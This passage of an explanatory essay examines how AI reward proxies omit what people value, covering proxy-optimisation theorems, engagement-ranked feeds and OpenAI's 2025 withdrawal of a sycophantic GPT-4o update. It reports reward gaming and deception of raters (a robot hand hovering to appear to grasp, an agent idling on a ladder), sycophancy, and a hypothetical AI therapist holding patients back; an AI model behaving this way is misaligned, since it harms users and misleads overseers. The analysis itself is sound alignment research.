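Criteria tended to miss more when more people judged, which would fit Collins's idea of collective knowledge, but the number of judges mostly depends on the type of decision. One person accepts an answer to her own question, about four reviewers assess a conference paper, and a crowd votes for a joke. The study cannot separate the effect of having many judges from other differences between these decisions.

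A clearer division appears in an appendix, where the criteria missed about 30% on average when people judged a whole composition, such as a story or a paper, but 13% when they judged an answer to a question or another response to a specific need. Much of what a good answer must do is clear from the question, whereas a story can succeed in ways its readers did not expect. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data.

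### Picking a favourite

A small difference in prediction can matter when a system has to choose one text from several. Spangher and colleagues examined 16 tasks in which people had made such a choice, and in 13 of them the full model's top-scoring text matched that choice more often than the criteria's did. The full model's success rate was 17 percentage points higher for citations and 6 points higher for stories. When the two methods picked different stories, the full model was right about three times for every two times the criteria were.

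They then had language models write new texts and compared how the two methods ranked them. On average, the full model's top-ranked text came at about the 70th percentile in the ranking by criteria, while the top-ranked text by criteria came at only about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top text by criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, while the full model's was a quieter first-person account with no dialogue. Across more than 7,000 generated stories, the criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

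The researchers compare this asymmetry to Goodhart's law and warn that training a system on stated criteria would push it away from what people like but have not stated. That is plausible, but it goes beyond the evidence. The asymmetry follows partly from how they built the models, since the full model could reflect the criteria and other qualities, while scores based on the criteria could reflect nothing else. No human judged the new texts, so both rankings may be wrong. The researchers also did not train a system on either kind of reward, and picking the best of about twenty stories exerts much weaker pressure than training does.

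### Approval is not value

These results suggest that an AI system can, to a modest extent, learn what people have not stated. For fiction at least, a model that learned from examples predicted readers' approval noticeably better than one that used a long list of criteria. It is less clear that people *could not* have stated what the list left out. The researchers do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, and no expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study. Interviewing fiction editors in detail, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses, might turn up criteria that the search missed.

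The study is also about what groups approve of, which can differ from what is good. Citations measure attention, as Spangher and colleagues point out, and a badly flawed paper can attract a lot of it. The difference is more serious when the judgement is moral. A model trained on Americans' opinions in 1958 would have learned to rate marriages between black and white people poorly. It might also have picked up unstated parts of that disapproval that no rubric contained, and that would have made its predictions more accurate.

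Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in ways people intend or value, often passes over this difference. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% based values on principles instead, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. By contrast, the OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 on human feedback in 2022 wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

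The percentages need some caution. Smart and colleagues started from four influential papers, all at least partly about training from human preferences, and looked for later papers that cited them. This sample was likely to contain many papers about preferences. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so they provide little evidence about the more recent use of rubrics and automatic checks.

Two of the researchers read each paper. Their paper reports average agreement of around 85%, but the figures it lists for 15 questions average about 70%. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

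| Question about each paper | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does it treat values as measurable? | 89% | 0.54 |
| Does it treat values as preferences or as principles? | 86% | 0.47 |
| Does it define value? | 75% | 0.22 |
| Does it treat values as fixed or as changing? | 51% | 0.13 |

The findings about measurement and preferences are therefore fairly solid, while the 79% depends more on who was reading. A separate review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), gives the last finding some support. It examined 172 papers, found mainly through a database search, and reported that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

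A missing definition is not always a problem. The first makers of thermometers had no good definition of temperature, and a team can make a chatbot's answers more popular without a theory of value. But anyone who describes the popular chatbot as aligned with human values needs some account of how popularity relates to those values.

### What choices leave out

Even a reward model that perfectly predicted how often people would choose reply A over reply B would lack information that matters to the man whose brother has died.

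It would not know the raters' reasons. One rater may choose A because it sounds sincere and another because it is shorter. Their identical choices do not show what to do when the sincere reply is the longer one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found a similar problem when they analysed how 1,500 people from 75 countries described, in their own words, how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides of an argument, and others wanted unpopular facts. When two of them prefer the same answer, their choice does not show which of these each wanted.

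Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also argue that comparisons cannot capture conditions such as "never sound human, unless otherwise asked", but that seems too strong. Raters see the request as well as the answers, so they can favour a formal reply to one request and a chatty reply to another, and a reward model can learn the difference. But it can learn only conditions that show up in the request, and the man's message does not say whether he is alone.

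Choices also don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose nine raters find the list of practical steps in reply B slightly more useful, and the tenth, whose own brother died last month, finds it cruel. The Bradley-Terry model gives B a lead of 2.2 points, the difference at which nine people in ten choose B. The lead would be the same if the nine had felt strongly and the tenth had hardly cared. The gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one reply, not how much better it is for anyone. Developers could ask raters how much they prefer the reply they chose, but would then face Robbins's problem of whether one person's "much better" means the same as another's.

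A single score also hides disagreement. In the survey, 131 people wanted AI systems to seem human and 76 wanted them not to. If their choices matched their wishes, 63% would pick the more human-sounding reply, and its score would be about 0.5 higher. A system trained only to raise its score would then sound human to everyone, including the 76 people who wanted the opposite. Companies can reduce this problem by letting users choose a style, but then they no longer rely on the score alone.

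Finally, raters can judge only what they see. The person who compared backflips saw nearly everything that mattered, because a backflip is over in a second. In another experiment that OpenAI described, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera because raters rewarded it for appearing to hold the object. Even an honest and careful rater who compares the two replies to the grieving man sees only the words, and never learns whether he slept that night or called his sister. Developers could ask him a week later whether the reply had helped. They would learn something from his answer that no number of raters could tell them, although he would have seen only one of the two replies.

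## What happens when an AI objective omits what people value?

A reward model that scores only the words of a reply to a grieving man leaves out whether he slept that night. This omission may do no harm if the highest-scoring replies also tend to help him sleep. It is more serious if the system can raise its score by giving up something that would have helped him. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to work out when an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before.

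### A robot with an incomplete list

The model contains a human, who cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. More of each attribute is always better for the human, but resources are limited, so once they run out, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The human gives the robot a proxy that is based on only some of the attributes. The robot then gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

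Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

This theorem does not show that the human loses overall, since the omitted attributes might hardly matter. Their other main theorem gives the conditions for a loss. Pick any level of overall value, however low. Whichever incomplete proxy the human chose, the robot will eventually push the world below that level if two conditions hold:

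1. Whatever level we pick, moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before or uses up more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the first condition fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete proxy forever while the human keeps returning to an acceptable level.

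### A feed with four goals

Their example is a company that recommends videos and posts. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of what they see and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four numbers. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose also that none of them can be negative.

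Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality takes some effort, and well-being is extremely hard. The company therefore tells its system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality. Suppose the feed initially shows the newest posts first, which gives low revenue and engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
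|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete proxy works well. Lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the limit (49 − 36), while raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses only 3. Once all four attributes reach 5, each further step takes more from diversity and well-being than it adds to the proxy. In the last step, the proxy gains about 0.1 while diversity and well-being lose 1 each. Because the proxy rises in every row, a manager who watched only the proxy would miss these losses.

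### When the loss has no limit

Overall value never falls below 14.1, because the system cannot reduce diversity or well-being any further once they reach zero. It would still stop at zero if the floor were removed, because a well-being of −1 has a square of 1 and would use up part of the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as meeting the conditions of their theorem about losses, but with this limit the loss cannot grow without bound.

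For an unlimited loss, an omitted attribute has to be able to get worse indefinitely, and each step down has to free resources that the system can use. Take a company that cares only about revenue, r, and well-being, w. Both start at 0, and their sum cannot exceed 0. Let overall value be

2 − 2^(−r) − 2^(−w)

Each further unit gained is then worth half as much as the last, and each further unit lost takes away twice as much as the last. Overall value starts at 0. If the system maximises revenue alone, overall value is about −6 when revenue has risen to 3 and well-being has fallen to −3, and about −1,022 when revenue is 10 and well-being is −10.

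Few real goods can get worse without limit. For example, a person can lose only as much sleep as they now get. So the theorem is more useful as a warning that a gain can cause far larger harm.

### How far the assumptions hold

Like the multitask model of the teacher who neglects curiosity to spend more time on drills, this model has a weakness: it assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. If miserable users close the app and stop seeing advertisements, letting well-being collapse would cost the company revenue, so a system that maximised revenue would preserve some well-being even if its objective omitted it. The Indian pupils who improved in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus also show that goods do not always compete.

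The robot also has to keep going until the proxy is as high as possible. A company that stopped at 5 for each attribute would gain 4 points of value. But to know when to stop, it would have to notice that diversity and well-being had become scarce, and it left out well-being because it could not measure well-being. If the feed had begun with 5 for every attribute, maximising the proxy would have reduced value from the first step.

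Finally, the theorems assume that the human never changes the proxy after setting it. Real companies often revise their objectives, and one of the proposed remedies is based on such revisions.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective that omits nothing can still go wrong if it treats a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine Alice, who dislikes the taste of vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. An assistant that learns from her choices might conclude that she enjoys vegetables and cook them more often, when she would have been happier with a healthier ice cream.

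They show that a small mistake of this kind can produce the worst possible result. Their example has three situations: an ordinary state worth 0, a means worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount, say 100. From the ordinary state, the system gets a chance to reach the means about once in 100 steps. It can then stay at the means or move on to the goal, which returns it to the ordinary state. A full round takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or roughly 0.97 a step.

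If the designer mistakenly gives 2 points for being at the means, which is only 2% of the reward for the goal, a full round earns 102 points by the mistaken score. That is 1 point per step, but staying at the means earns 2 per step. The system therefore stays there forever, and its true result is −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

The problem arises in this example because the system cannot reach the goal often and can stay indefinitely in a state that is promising but bad in itself.

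Learning from human choices can easily introduce this mistake. People who compare short clips tend to favour the one that looks more likely to end well, even if nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps by where they lead, a reward model trained in a standard way learns how promising each situation is instead of how good it is. In an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a system had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. Its learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so it climbed there and stayed.

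Marklund and colleagues also describe an imaginary AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists may ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist that earned reward for each short success might never ask for more than a minute, since a cured patient would need no more sessions.

The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorem about small mistakes covers only the three-situation example. A method published in 1999 also partly protects designers who write a reward by hand. They can reward the system for moving towards the goal and take that reward back when it moves away, so that it gains nothing by waiting on the ladder. But they must know which rewards are for progress and which are for the goal, and they cannot learn this from human choices alone.

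### What Twitter users said they wanted

Neither mathematical result shows how often these problems arise in real products. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines Twitter's feed, which resembles the example with four goals. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting which ones a user would engage with, for instance by replying, sharing or lingering.

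In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the engagement ranking differed from the newest-first feed.

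| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Political tweets in the engagement ranking were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

Users liked the engagement feed's tweets very slightly better than the newest ones, and they reported feeling a little happier as well as angrier, so these figures do not show that pursuing engagement made the feed worse overall. But users modestly preferred the political tweets from the newest-first feed, and Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. So people can spend more time on a feed even when it shows them political tweets they like less.

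One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want, which Milli and colleagues simulated by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest. The resulting feed was less angry and partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. Stated wishes are a proxy too, and they may omit goods such as understanding one's opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

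The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effects may not last. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which measured people's attitudes after two weeks to three months, found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

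### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after the release began. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give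 long-term satisfaction more weight.

The main signal apparently still discouraged flattery, but the extra signal tipped the balance toward it, so the objective did not simply omit honesty. The clearer omission was in OpenAI's pre-release tests, none of which specifically measured flattery. The test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on that feeling alone. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

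The episode shows that several favourable measurements can miss the same problem, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. It does not show that companies should trust their testers over their measurements. The value of the testers' unease, like that of the hospice nurse's certainty, depends on how often it is a false alarm, and OpenAI did not report this. It also did not report how much each change had contributed to the flattery.

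### Revising the objective

OpenAI corrected its mistake by reversing a change once it saw the results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how regular revision could work in their model. At each check, the human works out which attributes currently give the most value for the resources they use, and tells the robot to pursue those. In the feed example, these are initially revenue and engagement quality. At 5 each, no attribute gives more than any other, so the company stops there with the full 20 points.

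They also consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain, but this caution can prevent any improvement. If the feed must keep diversity and well-being at 7, the limit prevents the sum of revenue and engagement quality from rising above 2, so overall value stays at 16.

Combining the two ideas works better. The company could first let the system trade revenue against diversity while everything else stays fixed, which takes both to 5 and overall value to 18. It could then let the system trade engagement quality against well-being, which takes overall value to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating such exchanges leads to the best possible state, provided each attribute has diminishing returns.

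The main objection is that at each check the human must know how much every attribute is worth, including the ones she omitted because she could not measure them. The robot must also waste nothing, change the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and leave her free to change its objective. OpenAI could act within days because the flattery was obvious to users. If a chatbot gradually made people lonelier, a company might take years to notice and might not know which update was responsible.

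### Asking before acting

Another approach is to keep the system uncertain about its objective, so that it has a reason to consult people. Suppose a system thinks an action has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it acts at once, the expected result is 6 − 4 = 2 units of good. If it first asks a person who allows the action only when it would do good, the expected result is 6. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that an uncertain robot has an incentive to let people switch it off.

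But a system's uncertainty may not cover the values its objective omits. If it is unsure only whether revenue matters more than engagement quality, it has no reason to ask anyone about well-being. Asking also helps only if the person can recognise a bad action, and the users who welcomed the flattering answers might have approved them in advance.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that a system should keep more of a person's options open the less sure it is about what she wants. An AI adviser that could not tell whether a student preferred law or music might suggest a course that led to either. This is sensible for a student, but keeping options open takes time, and a dying man with one afternoon left may lose more from a cautious system than from one that guesses.

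### Norms and richer descriptions of value

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong thing for an AI system to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. A good tutor, for example, does not write a pupil's take-home exam, however much the pupil wants it. The norms of a role can therefore protect things of value that a user's ratings would leave out.

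Norms can omit what matters as easily as ratings can, as they did when doctors accepted surgery on newborns with little anaesthesia. Negotiating norms helps only if the people with most to lose can take part, and newborns cannot. Norms for new roles, such as what a good AI companion owes a lonely user, are also not yet settled.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions use "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. The paper argues that rankings alone hide people's reasons and that written instructions such as "be helpful" leave too much to interpretation. A thick model would work like a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence without determining what anyone says.

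Their main example is a method developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, who used a language model to interview Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews focused on what people would pay attention to in answering her, rather than whether they were for or against abortion. Some who began by citing the Bible came to emphasise her access to trusted mentors, or the link between her choice and her own faith. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map. In a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

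The method deliberately excludes anything that people want only as a means, so it directly addresses the mistake about Alice and her vegetables. But participants' perception of fairness is not evidence that a system trained on the results would behave well. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and Kanwal and Tran complain that the proposal describes what a coherent system would look like without giving a way to train one.

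An interview can bring out values that people hold but have not yet put into words, and a patient interviewer may find more of them than a questionnaire would. If a value cannot be put into words, however, the person may instead state a similar value that is easier to express, as the students who wrote about the humorous posters may have done. The map would then omit the original value, and its readers might think it complete.

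### Systems that change what people want

All these remedies are harder to apply if the system changes people's values while learning them. A recommender that offers more and more short clips may leave its users less willing to read anything long, and their next choices will then seem to confirm that they want clips. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that developers should govern both how well a system satisfies people's preferences and how it influences them.

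They propose five constraints. A system should not set a person's immediate wants against her deeper commitments, lead her to outcomes she will later regret, change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should protect her ability to shape her own future.

The limit on influence compares a person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as life without the system:

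sum over time of (distance between her preferences with the system and under the baseline) ≤ B

Here B is the total influence allowed. Suppose a woman's liking for long articles would have stayed at 6 out of 10 without a recommender, but with one it falls to 5, 4 and 3 over three months. The distances from where it would have been are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If B is 5, the recommender exceeds its limit in the third month. A separate limit applies to the distance at any one time.

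Nobody can observe the life she would have had without the recommender, though a company could estimate it by comparing users with similar people who did not use the system. Choosing the baseline is also a moral decision. For a compulsive gambler, a small distance from the baseline could mean that he is still addicted. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this and leave open how to measure distance, how large B should be and which baseline to use.

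The test of later regret has its own weakness, because it relies on the person's preferences at the end. A system that gradually persuaded someone to enjoy flattery could pass, since she would approve of it afterward. The limits on influence and on false beliefs are meant to prevent this, but they work only if somebody sets them well.

### Leaving some judgements to people

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the figures looked good. Testers can therefore influence the decision even though they may not be able to explain their judgement, so something of value can affect the outcome even if nobody has managed to measure it.

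The main objection is that people have limited time and their own blind spots. A few testers cannot read the conversations of 500 million users, and they may share tastes that many of those users don't. A tester who says "it feels off" may just dislike an unfamiliar tone. Some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about flattery.

A company can reduce these problems by treating a tester's unease as a reason to investigate. Her colleagues can collect the answers that bothered her, ask whether other testers react the same way, and build a test for whatever they find. Like the hospice nurse, she could also write down her predictions, so that the company could learn how often her unease came before complaints. The company would learn less about harms that users never complain about, and would still have to decide how much her judgement should count for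 those.
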